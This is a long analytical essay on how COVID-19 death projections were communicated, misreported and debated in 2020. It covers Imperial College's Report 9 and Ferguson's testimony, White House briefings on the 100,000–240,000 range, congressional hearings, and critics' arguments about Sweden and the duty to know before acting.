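Within minutes, other answers made the 20,000 figure look less secure. Bell asked how long suppression was feasible, and Ferguson said the country clearly could not stay locked down for a year. When Zarah Sultana asked how likely a winter peak was, Ferguson declined to give a figure because it depended on what ministers decided in three or four weeks' time and on what replaced lockdown. Later that morning, Chris Clarkson asked Vallance about alternating looser and stricter distancing, which was how Imperial had arrived at its low totals. Vallance replied that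 this was one group's modelling and that nobody yet knew the right way to lift the measures. The government had therefore not committed itself to the policy behind the 20,000 figure, and MPs could rely on that figure only for as long as suppression held.

Bell also quoted the report's conclusion that suppression was "the only viable strategy". In *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, Ferguson (2023) explained that by "viable" he had meant a policy that met the government's aim of not overwhelming the NHS, and that he saw suppression only as the least bad option. He also wrote that UK pandemic planning before 2020 had never included keeping demand within NHS capacity, and that the sometimes unspoken assumption was that hospitals would ration care severely. But when Sultana asked Vallance whether the earlier mitigation strategy had involved exceeding intensive-care capacity,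 he told MPs that this had never been the strategy.

The figure for mitigation came up only when Bell asked whether the measures might cause more deaths through economic damage than they prevented. Ferguson called this a valid consideration when weighing "over 200,000 deaths" against the cost of preventing them. He added that as many as half to two thirds of those dying of COVID-19 might have died by the end of the year anyway. He said policy had depended less on that debate than on the evidence that the NHS could not cope.

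### A higher R0 at the end of the session

Near the end, Clark read out a question from Graham Stringer, an absent member, about how sensitive the model was to its inputs. Ferguson said that epidemics in Europe were growing faster than the early Chinese data had suggested, so his team was raising its best estimate of R0 from about 2.5 to about 3 or slightly more.

The higher estimate of R0 raised the share of transmission that Britain had to block from 60% to two thirds. Ferguson said the change strengthened the case for the new restrictions. His best estimate was now also above 2.6, the highest value in *Report 9*, so the totals he had cited a few minutes earlier from its suppression runs no longer covered it. In those runs, a higher R0 always meant more deaths.

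Clark asked whether the reassurance about hospitals depended on the inputs not changing again, and Ferguson doubted that further changes would undermine his conclusions. Nobody asked how the new R0 affected the estimate of 20,000 deaths.

### The "500,000 to 20,000" reports

Two early British accounts led with hospitals. The headline of *Coronavirus*, Forrest's (2020) report for The Independent, was about the NHS coping with a surge. Johns did not mention the death figure in *J-IDEA’s Neil Ferguson tells MPs lockdown can help NHS manage coronavirus*, published on Imperial's own website.

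The story that spread in the United States relied heavily on an article by David Adam in New Scientist. In the passage that other outlets quoted, Adam wrote that UK deaths were "now unlikely to exceed 20,000" and mentioned the restrictions. The passage did not include Ferguson's remark that the number came from the report of 16 March. That omission and the word "now" made it easy to mistake 20,000 for a new estimate.

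On 26 March, The Daily Wire published *Epidemiologist Behind Highly-Cited Coronavirus Model Drastically Downgrades Projection*, which credited lockdown with part of the fall but also argued that the higher R0 meant more people had the virus, so it killed a smaller share of them. The Washington Times attributed the change to new data on how fast the virus spread, and linked it to a University of Oxford study in which half the country might already have been infected. Ferguson had rejected that scenario at the hearing. His team had looked at Italian villages where everyone had been swabbed, and infection levels there were far lower.

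The mistake also appeared on the political left. *Good news* (2020), a post on the left-leaning American blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, described a massive downward revision, though its headline linked this to Britain's new policy. The post inferred from the higher R0 that more cases must be mild, until a reader pointed out that this did not follow. It also raised a question that no MP had raised, which was whether the 20,000 figure assumed that restrictions would last a year or more.

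A faster epidemic needn't be a milder one. Suppose that in two epidemics, one faster than the other, 1% of infected people die, three weeks after infection. One death today then implies that 100 people caught the virus on a single day three weeks ago. If daily infections double every five days, about 1,800 people catch it today. If they double every three and a half days, 6,400 do. Deaths look rarer beside current infections in the faster epidemic only because most of the people who will die haven't died yet.

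By the evening of 26 March, the misreading had reached the White House. According to the Washington Examiner (2020), Deborah Birx told reporters that the British team had adjusted its number from "half a million to 20,000" and that her colleagues were studying why.

### The corrections

Ferguson posted his clarification on Twitter the same day. The Washington Examiner reported that he stood by his estimate of lethality, wrote that the virus, if anything, seemed slightly more transmissible than he had previously thought, and still expected up to about 500,000 deaths without the restrictions. Imperial also released new projections that day, which The Washington Times covered in a separate article. They included 40 million deaths worldwide if governments did not intervene, which suggests that the team had not abandoned its high figures.

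Others had also begun to rebut the story. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, asked Adam whether The Daily Wire had represented his article fairly, and he called its claims "dangerous nonsense". He said the estimates were lower because the UK had changed its approach. National Review (2020), a conservative magazine, pointed out that both numbers were in the original paper. When readers objected that Ferguson had at least abandoned the idea of restrictions lasting until a vaccine, the magazine replied that the totals below 20,000 came from model runs in which lockdowns returned repeatedly. It thought the report's real weakness was that it had not modelled widespread testing and contact tracing, the likely next step.

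AIER, an American free-market research institute, criticized the coverage in both weeks. It said the press had first reported 2.2 million American and 510,000 British deaths as predictions, although the Imperial researchers had called that outcome unlikely, and had then erred in the opposite direction.

The corrections fixed only some of the errors. The Daily Wire added Ferguson's statement and replaced its headline, which had incorrectly suggested that he had called his own model wrong. But the new headline still described him as "drastically" downgrading his projection, and the faulty reasoning about mortality stayed in the text. Two days after its first story, The Washington Times (2020) matched 500,000, 260,000 and 20,000 deaths to the correct policies, but the same article still suggested that Ferguson was more hopeful about hospitals because the virus had turned out to be more widespread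 and less severe. Soon afterwards, when Britain had recorded 1,228 deaths, the British news site The Canary still called 20,000 a "revised figure".

### What had changed since 16 March

Ferguson had not revised his projections, in the sense of giving new numbers for the same conditions. For no response, he gave 510,000 deaths in the report and about 500,000 in his clarification. For suppression, he gave MPs a round number within the report's range. The only input he changed was R0, which he raised.

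The figures differed because the policy had changed. The projections were 510,000 deaths if the government did nothing, and 20,000 if it suppressed the virus and kept it suppressed. Both outcomes were still possible on 16 March, at least on paper, but by 25 March ministers had ruled out doing nothing.

The headlines were partly right, because a sensible forecast of British deaths should have fallen sharply in those nine days. In the simplified two-future example, someone who gave "no response" an even chance on 16 March would have expected 265,000 deaths, then 20,000 once lockdown had removed that possibility. P(C) had changed, but P(D | C) had not. "Expected deaths fall after lockdown" would have been a fair headline. "Scientist cuts his estimate" led readers towards concluding that the danger had been exaggerated and the restrictions were unnecessary, even though the lower number depended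 on those restrictions.

### Peers ask how the models work

On 2 June, members of the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee asked more about method when they questioned Ferguson and three other modellers: Ellen Brooks Pollock of Bristol, Matt Keeling of Warwick and Adam Kucharski of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine.

Baroness Young of Old Scone asked what kinds of model there were and how many the government used. Brooks Pollock said that nearly all of them sort people into states such as susceptible, infectious or recovered, and differ mainly in how they represent contact between people. Brooks Pollock estimated that about seven groups were running some 40 models. Ferguson thought it made more sense to count groups rather than models, because most of the disagreement came from how each group interpreted the data. Nobody knew, for instance, how readily young children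 caught or passed on the virus, so estimates of the effect of reopening schools varied. Four groups had studied reopening and produced different numbers, but they ranked the options in the same order.

Kucharski made a similar point about R0, for which his team had tried values from 1.5 to 4. The ranking of isolation, contact tracing and distancing changed less with R0 than the size of their effects did. This suggests that legislators can trust a model's comparison of policies more than its total for any one policy, such as the total on which the March hearings had concentrated.

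The modellers acknowledged the limits of their models. Keeling said that models predict the early growth of an outbreak well but become much less certain near the peak. He added that even if he knew 85% of people were obeying lockdown, he could not tell how far R had fallen. Ferguson said that before lockdown the modellers had assumed a 75% drop in contacts outside the home, and that the real drop was closer to 85%. On its own, that error would have made the projected deaths too high.

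Viscount Ridley asked about Sweden, which had not locked down. He said that researchers at Uppsala University had adapted an Imperial model and forecast more than 90,000 Swedish deaths by the end of May without a lockdown, when the actual number was 4,350. Ferguson replied that Uppsala had built its own model, but he did not explain why the forecast had failed. When Ridley persisted, Ferguson said that Swedes had distanced themselves a good deal anyway, bringing R down to around one, and that this had gone "quite a long way" towards the effect of a lockdown. So Sweden had not met the condition of no change in behaviour. Ferguson was also conceding that measures short of lockdown could achieve more than a simple choice between lockdown and nothing would suggest.

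Peers also heard "worst case" used in two senses that are easy to confuse. Keeling said that the "very alarmist values" of the early weeks described a worst case in which the country just let the epidemic run. Ferguson was referring to the government's reasonable worst case, which had been close to his own best estimate. The two statements are compatible because doing nothing was the worst available policy, but the calculations used central estimates of R0 and the fatality ratio, so there was no reason to expect the virus to be less transmissible or less deadly than assumed. In his second witness statement, Ferguson suggested that the "worst case" label may have contributed to the government's gradual response.

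Baroness Manningham-Buller recalled Vallance's remark that 20,000 deaths would be a good result. She said it had seemed deeply shocking at the time and the toll was now nearly double that, and asked what explained the gap between the early modelling and the outcome. She treated the number as the modellers' prediction, whereas Vallance had called it a hope. Keeling answered that 20,000 had been the figure if things went well, and admitted that modellers might have "dropped the ball" on care homes and hospitals. He said that long-term predictions were much harder than short-term ones, and that although the models often had wide confidence intervals, "only the mean is reported".

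## How the figures reached the White House and Congress

British legislators could question the people who built the models. In the United States, the figures went to the president's coronavirus task force, and two of its members, Deborah Birx and Anthony Fauci, explained them to the public at White House briefings.

### From London and Seattle to the task force

*Report 9* projected 2.2 million deaths in the United States if nobody responded. It came out on the day the White House issued its first distancing guidelines, so if the projection shaped them, the task force must have had it before publication. Officials said the projection convinced President Donald Trump to stop dismissing the outbreak, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Experts, Trump's advisers doubt White House's 240,000 coronavirus deaths estimate*.

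Trump's account is hard to reconcile with that. On 29 March, almost two weeks after the guidelines, he said it was the "first time I've heard that number", according to the White House transcript. In the same answer he said his advisers had been talking to him for a long time about what would happen if the country did nothing, so he may have known the warning without the figure. Either way, his remarks make it less certain that one British report reversed American policy in a day.

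IHME's estimates followed on 26 March. They included a separate curve for each state, which IHME could update daily. Birx later said that no other model gave the task force as much detail about timing.

Trump had been hoping to reopen the country by Easter, 12 April. CNN (2020) reported that Fauci and Birx talked him out of it in a private presentation. They warned of 100,000 to 200,000 deaths, and more if he lifted the guidelines early. Some of his political advisers distrusted the numbers and thought the restrictions went too far, but Trump had also heard that polls showed support for keeping them. On Sunday 29 March he extended the guidelines to 30 April and promised to publish the supporting data on Tuesday 31 March.

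### The slide of 31 March

Birx's main slide showed a tall blue curve for an unchecked epidemic and a much lower stippled curve beneath it. She said the tall curve represented 1.5 to 2.2 million deaths. The slide gave 100,000 to 240,000 for the lower curve, although Birx said "100,000 to 200,000". When a reporter asked about the long tail on the right, she said the curves were a "generic picture" of what happens when a country mitigates an epidemic. Another slide showed IHME's projection that daily deaths would peak within two weeks.

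A reporter asked why the range went up to 240,000. According to CNN's *White House Coronavirus Task Force Briefing* (2020), a transcript of the event, Birx said the top end assumed outbreaks like New York's in 10 or 15 metropolitan areas, which she did not believe would happen. The top end therefore described a separate scenario, not just uncertainty about a single one.

It was even harder to tell what Americans had to do for the lower range to apply. Between 29 and 31 March, Fauci and Birx gave several different conditions for roughly the same number.

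| Date | Speaker | Deaths | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Fauci | 100,000 is possible | The country mitigates less than it is trying to |
| 30 March | Birx | Up to 200,000 | People do things "almost perfectly" |
| 31 March | Birx | 100,000 to 200,000 | Not everyone does everything they should |
| 31 March, later in the briefing | Birx and Fauci | 100,000 to 200,000 | "Full mitigation" |

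The 30 March quotation comes from *The White House unveiled its coronavirus model. Here's what we know* (Chow, 2020), and the other entries come from the White House transcripts. On Sunday, 100,000 deaths would have meant that Americans had not done enough, but by Tuesday evening it was the best result the models projected even if Americans did everything they could.

A reporter asked how anyone could push deaths below 100,000 if that was already the figure for full mitigation. Fauci replied that the model might change as more data came in, and that models are only "as good as the assumptions you put into them". That was a sensible answer, but it meant that deaths could be lower only if the model was wrong. At other points Fauci said that people could bring the number down by trying harder, which makes sense only if the projection was based on less than full effort. He also told Americans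 to prepare for 100,000 deaths but not to accept them as inevitable.

News reports gave the projected death toll under the strictest measures. CBS News wrote that 100,000 to 240,000 Americans "will die" if the country took "full mitigation" measures. Madhani, Freking and Alonso-Zaldivar (2020), in *Trump warns Americans to brace*, wrote that there "could be" that many deaths even if people followed the guidelines.

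### Where the range came from

Birx gave several explanations of where the range came from. On 29 March she said her team had reviewed 12 models, then gone "back to the drawing board" and built its own estimate from reported cases, using methods developed for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. On 31 March she thanked five or six modellers, from Harvard, Columbia, Northeastern and Imperial, for showing how far distancing could lower the curve. Later in that briefing she said the projection drew heavily on Italy's experience, and then on "looking at all the models".

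These accounts could all describe the same calculation, but they didn't give enough detail for anyone outside the White House to repeat it. Journalists interpreted them differently. NPR's *5 Key Facts Not Explained In White House COVID-19 Projections* described the range as the administration's own modelling, while Chow described it as a combination of Imperial's model and half a dozen others.

Imperial's report cannot have been the only source of the lower range, because it projected over a million American deaths even with mitigation and gave no American total for suppression.

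That left IHME as the main public support for the range. Birx said on 29 March that Christopher Murray's group had been working in parallel, without the task force knowing, and had "ended up at the same numbers". The numbers were close but not identical. The White House slide's lowest figure was above IHME's central estimate of about 81,000, and its highest was 78,000 above the top of IHME's interval.

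Even a closer match would have been weak evidence, because the two estimates were not fully independent. Both drew on the few places where the epidemic was already far advanced. If those places were a poor guide to the rest of the country, both estimates would have been wrong in the same direction. Birx acknowledged that data from New York, New Jersey and Connecticut weighed heavily on the IHME model and could push its peak too high. Natalie Dean, a biostatistician at the University of Florida, had the opposite worry, calling the model "inherently optimistic" because it assumed that every state would respond as quickly as China had.

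### What the briefing left out

Nobody at the briefing said what period the range covered. One reporter asked whether the IHME slide showed deaths continuing into June. Birx said, "This is June," and then, "It's a projection." Another reporter took the range to mean 50,000 deaths a month for a couple of months, and Fauci did not correct him. Chow reported that the range ran to mid-June, while NPR reported that it covered the current wave of infections.

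The period each curve covers matters when both appear on one slide, because Imperial's estimate of 2.2 million deaths covered a whole epidemic. If the lower range stopped in the summer, as IHME's did, the gap between the curves came partly from distancing and partly from leaving out later deaths.

The policy assumptions were also missing, and NPR got them from two IHME researchers. The model assumed every state would impose full restrictions within a week and keep them until 1 June. The president's guidelines ended on 30 April and were not binding, so IHME had ignored them and counted only state governments' orders. Murray said that easing restrictions at the end of April would certainly cause a significant rebound, and that his team was still working out how large it would be.

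Officials presented a projection that assumed restrictions in every state, and minutes later, in the same briefing, declined to press for them. No one pointed out the connection. When reporters asked about Florida, which had no statewide stay-at-home order, Vice President Mike Pence said the task force would defer to state and local authorities. Trump said he would step in only if a governor did something obviously wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that Alabama and Missouri had no such orders either. Shortly before the briefing began, CNN's medical correspondent, Sanjay Gupta, had told viewers that the University of Washington's figures assumed distancing until the end of May.

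Murray also told NPR that, as a rough guess, at least 95% of Americans would still be susceptible in June. The virus could then come "right back" unless the country had a strong plan to stop it. On that view, deaths by the summer would be only part of the total, but nothing on the slide showed this.

### Doubts among modellers and advisers

Some of the modellers whose work the White House had used could not tell where the range came from, though they did not say it was wrong. Jeffrey Shaman, an epidemiologist at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his own projections did not go far enough into the future to produce such a death toll, and that nobody knew how people would behave or whether the virus was seasonal. He thought US deaths could still stay under 100,000.

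Marc Lipsitch, who directs Harvard's Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics, recalled that the White House got in touch on a Tuesday and wanted answers by Thursday. He first said his group couldn't work that fast, but it eventually sent some numbers for "very specific scenarios". Harvard's numbers were therefore conditional projections, but the slide showed a range without the scenarios.

A White House representative said the task force was withholding the models to protect the modellers' confidentiality, since many had offered their work unasked and did not want publicity. This is a fair reason for not publishing other people's work, but it doesn't explain why the task force also withheld its own estimate, which Birx said her team had built from reported cases.

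Some people inside the government also doubted the projections. Two officials told the newspaper that Fauci had said at a task force meeting that week, "I've looked at all the models" and "They don't tell you anything." In public, he had just called the one behind the range "a good model". The private remark is second-hand and from anonymous sources, but it is close to his warning about assumptions at the podium. Three officials said that Robert Redfield, the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the vice president's office also questioned the projections.

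Officials also said that the administration sometimes picked projections with "an audience of one" in mind, meaning Trump. A single frightening range may be enough to persuade a president not to reopen at Easter. That would partly explain why the projections left out what governors and hospital managers needed to know, including when the deaths would come and what each state had to do in the meantime.

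### How 2.2 million became the measure of success

On 29 March Trump asked Birx to explain "the 2.2 million, if we did nothing". He then said that if the country could hold deaths to between 100,000 and 200,000, "we all, together, have done a very good job".

Two days later Trump said he didn't think doing nothing would have been possible, because "you would have had people dying all over the place", in hotel lobbies and on aeroplanes, and it could not have gone on for long. That was a good reason not to measure success against the no-response projection, and Ferguson and colleagues had also called that scenario unlikely. Yet Trump immediately went on to compare his own policy with that number.

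He also used the figure to justify spending. The relief bill he had just signed cost $2.2 trillion, which he said no longer sounded like a lot compared with 2.2 million deaths. Taken literally, that is $1 million for each death prevented. If the realistic alternative to federal action was 200,000 extra deaths instead of 2.2 million, the cost would be $11 million each. Neither amount means much, since most of the money went to workers and businesses that had lost income, but the elevenfold difference comes entirely from the choice of baseline.

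To work out how many lives a policy saved, one has to compare deaths under that policy with deaths under whatever would have replaced it:

lives saved = expected deaths without the policy − expected deaths with it

For the 30-day extension, "without the policy" means that the federal guidelines lapse but many governors keep their own orders and frightened people stay at home. Nobody had published a projection for that case. Suppose, for illustration, that it would have led to 400,000 deaths, against 200,000 with the extension. The extension would then have saved 200,000 lives. Someone who starts from 2.2 million deaths would instead credit it with saving 2 million, ten times as many, because that calculation also includes the lives saved by governors' orders and people's own precautions.

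Birx made a more modest claim on 29 March, saying that the extension had the potential to save "hundreds of thousands" of lives. At a hearing on 31 July, Steve Scalise, the senior Republican on a House select committee on the pandemic, said that 30 more days could save "1 million, maybe 2 million more lives", and that Trump announced the plan "and did save those lives". The exchange is in CNN's *Fauci, Top Health Experts Testify on U.S. Virus Response* (2020). Scalise mentioned no model, but his upper figure is about 2.2 million minus the White House range.

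IHME's model, which Birx had cited in support of the range, does not support this claim, because it included no effect from the president's guidelines. The guidelines may still have worked indirectly, by persuading governors to act. At the March briefing, a reporter said that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had promised to give great weight to any task force recommendation to issue a stay-at-home order. This indirect effect might have been large, but no one had measured it.

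A baseline of 2.2 million deaths also makes it almost impossible for the response to look like a failure. CNN's *U.S. Coronavirus Death Toll Tops 14,000* (2020) reported that by 8 April a "White House model" had cut its projected toll from 80,000 to 60,000. Because the baseline did not change, each cut raised the implied number of lives saved. When deaths later passed the lower projections, the total still looked small beside 2.2 million.

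James Clyburn, the Democrat who chaired the July hearing, made a different comparison. The country had just reached 150,000 deaths, and he held up a chart of new cases in the United States and the European Union, where cases had fallen after the spring. Fauci said the reasons for the difference were complex and first pointed to how much more fully European countries had shut down. The comparison is imperfect because the countries differ in many ways, but it had the advantage of using observed cases rather than projections.

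### Congress in March and May

Members of Congress asked about the course of the epidemic at hearings on 11 March, 6 May and 12 May, but no modeller from Imperial or IHME testified at any of them. All but two of the witnesses were federal officials. In the Commons, Greg Clark had read a number back to the person who produced it and been corrected, but members of Congress could not do this at these hearings.

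The House Committee on Oversight and Reform held its hearing on 11 March, five days before Imperial published its report. The White House had called the witnesses to an emergency meeting, so the chairwoman, Carolyn Maloney, cut the opening statements from 30 minutes to 10. In the official transcript, House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Coronavirus Preparedness and Response* (2020), she cited testing figures, comparing about 4,900 people tested by the CDC with more than 196,000 in South Korea. Jim Jordan, the senior Republican, repeated Pence's assurance that Americans' risk of catching the virus "remains low".

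Fauci told the committee that things would get worse. According to Jaipragas, in *US coronavirus cases could hit 'many millions'*, Fauci said that "many millions" of Americans could be infected and that the country had to keep out infections from abroad and "contain and mitigate" at home. Jordan could have been right about the risk that day, when the CDC had counted 647 cases, but in an epidemic that doubles every few days, the risk on one day is a poor guide to the risk a month later. Fauci also said a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. That was roughly how long Imperial's suppression policy, which nobody in the room had yet seen, would have to last.

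Rashida Tlaib, a Democrat from Michigan, submitted a news article titled "Congressional Doctor Predicts 70-150 Million COVID 19 Cases", which was the closest thing to a projection that any member put on the record. That many cases would be 21% to 45% of the US population, compared with 81% in Imperial's no-response run. The title includes neither a condition for the prediction nor a number of deaths. At the death rate implied by Imperial's US figures, about 0.8% of those infected, it would mean roughly 600,000 to 1.2 million deaths.

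The White House figures were well known by 6 May, when a House Appropriations subcommittee held a hearing on the coronavirus response. PBS's *House committee holds hearing on coronavirus response* reported that the White House had stopped Fauci from appearing. Tom Frieden, a former director of the CDC, and Caitlin Rivers, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins, testified instead.

In a clip broadcast on Connecticut Public's *Coronavirus Update* (2020), Frieden said that the country would have at least 100,000 deaths by the end of May, and that he was "just calculating forward" from infections already documented. The number matched the bottom of the White House range, but Frieden needed hardly any assumptions about restrictions to reach it. Deaths lag so far behind infections that most of the people who would die in May had already caught the virus, and no change of policy could do much for them.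 Frieden also gave a date, so anyone could check his forecast, and the American count passed 100,000 on 27 May.

The rest of the hearing was largely about how to reopen. Frieden called for widespread testing, isolation of people who tested positive, contact tracing and quarantine. In *The United States COVID-19 epidemic* (2020), Rivers drew on reports she had co-written about reopening safely. According to a post quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Minus Fauci, House panel searches for next steps on virus* (2020), she told Andy Harris, a Maryland Republican, that local economies could not recover while people feared infection, and Harris answered that going into a business was the customer's choice. Neither cited a model, but Rivers was describing the voluntary caution that the 2.2 million figure leaves out.

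Fauci appeared before the Senate health committee on 12 May, alongside Redfield and two other health officials. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, wanted schools to open in the autumn and pointed to the low death rate among children in New York. He said the history of the pandemic would be one of "wrong prediction, after wrong prediction, after wrong prediction". He concluded that "power needs to be dispersed because people make wrong predictions", as quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Anthony Fauci And Rand Paul Had A Tense Exchange*.

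Paul's argument has some merit. A single national rule based on a bad forecast hurts everybody, whereas school districts that decide separately will at least make different mistakes. But Paul treated all the numbers as forecasts. Frieden's could have been wrong in the way he meant. The 2.2 million figure depended on a condition the country had not met, so it could not be wrong in that way, and the White House range was hard to judge because nobody had said what date it ran to. School boards would also still need projections if power were dispersed, since they would have to guess what would happen if they opened their schools.

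Fauci said that he had never made himself out to be the "end all" and that he was "humble about making broad predictions", according to KFF Health News' *Fauci, Health Officials Paint Sobering Picture Of A Country Ill-Prepared To Reopen*. He did not defend the models but turned to a risk that doctors were already seeing, a "strange inflammatory syndrome" in some children with the virus.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked about the federal response at the same hearing. Fauci agreed with her that the country had to do more to contain the virus and prevent a second wave, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2020). In its summary, her office complained that there was too little testing and no national contact tracing programme. Testing and contact tracing would have to control the virus once the states lifted their restrictions.

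## The case that the projections were alarmist

Critics outside Congress made more careful versions of Rand Paul's complaint about one wrong prediction after another. Their four main charges, mostly against Imperial, were that governments acted on a figure nobody expected to come true, that Sweden's outcome proved the modelling wrong, that the computer program was unfit for the job, and that Ferguson had a long record of false alarms.

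### A headline figure that nobody expected

Critics can most easily attack the 510,000 figure by quoting the people who produced it. Ferguson later told the New Statesman that the no-response case "was never really going to happen". *The Epistemic Duties of Philosophers* (van Basshuysen and White, 2021) quotes this remark in his defence. Yet this was the number most people heard. Critics ask why a scenario that the modellers did not believe in played such a large part in persuading people.

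*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) extended the complaint to epidemic forecasting in general. Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, thought that forecasts had overstated the pandemic's growth and effects. He wanted more reliable information before governments made multibillion-dollar decisions, according to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020).

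The risk theorist Nassim Taleb, his opponent in that debate, also thought forecasting had failed, but because pandemic deaths are "fat-tailed". Most outbreaks stay small, while a few are so large that they dominate any average. A single expected number is therefore a poor guide to pandemic deaths, however good the model. On this view, a forecast that turns out too high does not show that caution was a mistake. Taleb summarized his view as "both forecasters and their critics are wrong", as quoted in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

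Later evaluations partly support Ioannidis. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two thirds of the models of American case numbers did no better than assuming cases would stay where they were. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* scored about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. While cases were rising in three of the big waves, fewer than half of the 95% intervals contained the true figure.

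These were forecasts of cases, mostly for the next few weeks. Their poor scores do not show that they tended to be too high, and do not measure the accuracy of *Report 9*, which compared policies over two years. The total for an unchecked epidemic is easier to calculate than next month's cases because it does not depend on timing.

A fairer test of *Report 9* uses the scenario closest to what Britain did. Three philosophers, Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant, argued that the report was "overly pessimistic" about intensive care. Van Basshuysen and White (2021) tested that claim in *Were Lockdowns Justified*. By 20 March, schools had closed, general distancing was in force and new intensive-care cases had risen by about 300 in a week. For measures triggered at 300 new intensive-care cases a week and an R0 of 2.4, *Report 9* projected peak demand of 4,000 beds. At the April peak,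 patients occupied roughly 3,900 intensive-care beds in England alone.

The projection van Basshuysen and White chose was close to the actual peak in demand for beds, though they had a whole table of scenarios to choose from. With an R0 of 2.2 and a trigger of 100, the projected peak was only 1,600 beds. That scenario was too low, so it does not support the claim that the report was alarmist. Ferguson also told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in June that the real restrictions were "a good deal more draconian" than the modelled ones, under which most people would still have gone to work. Tougher restrictions should have kept demand below the projection, so if anything the projection was too optimistic.

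It is also doubtful that the projected 510,000 deaths decided British policy. Ferguson told the same hearing that three things had made the case for lockdown clear: cases seemed to be doubling every four days, between 0.5% and a little over 1% of infected people would die, and the NHS would not be able to cope. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who sat on the government's modelling subgroup, called the doubling time the key driver. The no-response total seems to have influenced the advisers less than it influenced the public argument and Trump's account of his own success.

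### The duty to know before acting

Governments may have been at fault even if the modellers did nothing wrong. Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant (2020), in *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, start from the liberal principle that the state must justify taking away people's freedom. The greater the restriction, the stronger the evidence must be. A court may not imprison a defendant on weak evidence, even though letting a guilty person go is dangerous too. Lockdown was a very large restriction, and in their view the data and models behind it did not meet any plausible standard of evidence.

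Winsberg and colleagues argue that, by default, the government may not restrict people when the evidence is poor on every side. They do not claim that milder policies were better justified, and they accept that, on a plain count of harms and benefits, staying open was just as hard to justify as closing down.

Van Basshuysen and White first dispute the facts. Winsberg and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's figure of 3.4% to show that early estimates were inflated, but that figure was the share of *reported cases* who had died. Imperial instead used a figure of 0.9% of all infections, which later evidence broadly supported.

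They also question, more tentatively, whether the standard suits an emergency, which the philosopher Tom Sorell defines as a situation with a risk of great harm and a need to act quickly to avert it. A government that had to meet the normal standard of proof could never act in time. A court can usually adjourn without the harm growing much, but if infections double every three to four days, a two-week wait for better data means 11 to 25 times as many new infections a day by the end of it.

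This reply works better for March than for May, and Winsberg and colleagues objected to continuing lockdowns as well as to adopting them. They wrote that they could find no peer-reviewed paper showing that universal lockdowns worked against any epidemic. Van Basshuysen and White point out that by early May, peer-reviewed studies had found that lockdowns reduced transmission. So the evidence for lockdowns improved as the emergency became a weaker excuse for acting without it.

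The critics made the kind of mistake they complained of when they wrote about the harms of lockdown. Winsberg and colleagues wrote that American deaths connected to layoffs "might already be in the same ballpark" as deaths from the virus. Their source was a short LinkedIn article from April 2020. In its worst-case scenario, lockdown lasted through May, 47 million people were out of work, and 84,872 people died from overdoses and suicide, equal to 63% of the COVID-19 deaths IHME was then projecting by 4 August. The article's expected figure was 41,067 deaths. Unemployment actually peaked at about 23 million. The philosophers had taken the worst case of a conditional projection, left out the condition, and presented it as something that might already have happened.

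Woolhouse made a better version of the point to MPs. He had supported lockdown in March as a short-term "panic measure", but he had seen a full estimate only of the harm from the virus. He knew of no comparable analysis of what lockdown did to other healthcare, mental health, children's education or the economy. Ministers therefore had only a general sense of lockdown's harms to compare with a large, specific number of deaths, though this does not mean the projected deaths were too high.

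### Sweden

Sweden relied mainly on recommendations and kept its schools open for children up to 16, so critics treat it as a test of how other countries would have fared with milder restrictions. The Uppsala projection that Viscount Ridley put to Ferguson in the Lords came from *Intervention strategies against COVID-19 and their estimated impact on Swedish healthcare capacity* (Gardner, Willem and colleagues, 2020). The researchers simulated all 10 million Swedes in households, schools and workplaces, and described their model as based on Ferguson's work.

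The abstract gives 96,000 deaths by 1 July, with an interval from 52,000 to 183,000, under Swedish policy as it stood on 10 April. Demand for intensive care would peak in May at more than 40 times the pre-pandemic capacity. Even the paper is unclear about which policy the 96,000 assumes, because a summary box gives the same figure for an epidemic without mitigation and adds that Swedish policy would reduce it by about 15%.

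Either way, the projection was far too high. Mahase reported in the BMJ that Sweden had counted only 5,880 deaths by late September, almost three months after the projection's end date. Even the bottom of the projected interval was nearly nine times that number.

The model's main error was overestimating infections. It projected that half of all susceptible Swedes would catch the virus within 30 to 37 days of 21 March. Blood tests later suggested that about 11% of people in the Stockholm region had been infected in the whole first wave, according to *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*. Gardner and colleagues had written that serious errors in the data or in current knowledge of the disease would show up as a gap between their predictions and events.

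It is harder to say whether Imperial was responsible for this failure. Ferguson replied to Ridley that Uppsala had built its own model. That is true of the program, which Gardner and colleagues wrote and published themselves. But they copied the general design and some of the numbers from Imperial's model, including the assumption that closing schools raises students' contacts in the community by 25%.

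The two models' results also differ too much for Sweden to be a direct test of *Report 9*. Van Basshuysen and White note that the Swedish model projected more than 15,000 deaths by the end of April even under its strictest policy. Imperial's highest total for Great Britain with all four suppression measures was 48,000 deaths over two years. Adjusted for population alone, that would be about 7,500 deaths in Sweden.

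AIER's online magazine, The Daily Economy, criticized the projections most forcefully. In April 2020, its article *Imperial College Model Applied to Sweden Yields Preposterous Results* still conceded that judging Imperial's British and American projections would take more data and more openness about the code. A year later, *The Failure of Imperial College Modeling Is Far Worse than We Knew* cited more damaging evidence, Swedish projections that Imperial itself had made. These were in a spreadsheet attached to Report 12, the team's estimates for countries around the world, published on 26 March 2020.

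| Imperial's scenario for Sweden | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No response | 66,393 at an R0 of 2.4; up to 90,157 |
| Distancing by the whole population | 30,434 at an R0 of 2.4; up to 42,473 |
| The same, with extra protection for older people | 16,192 to 33,878 |
| Suppression, with contacts cut by 75% | 14,518 |
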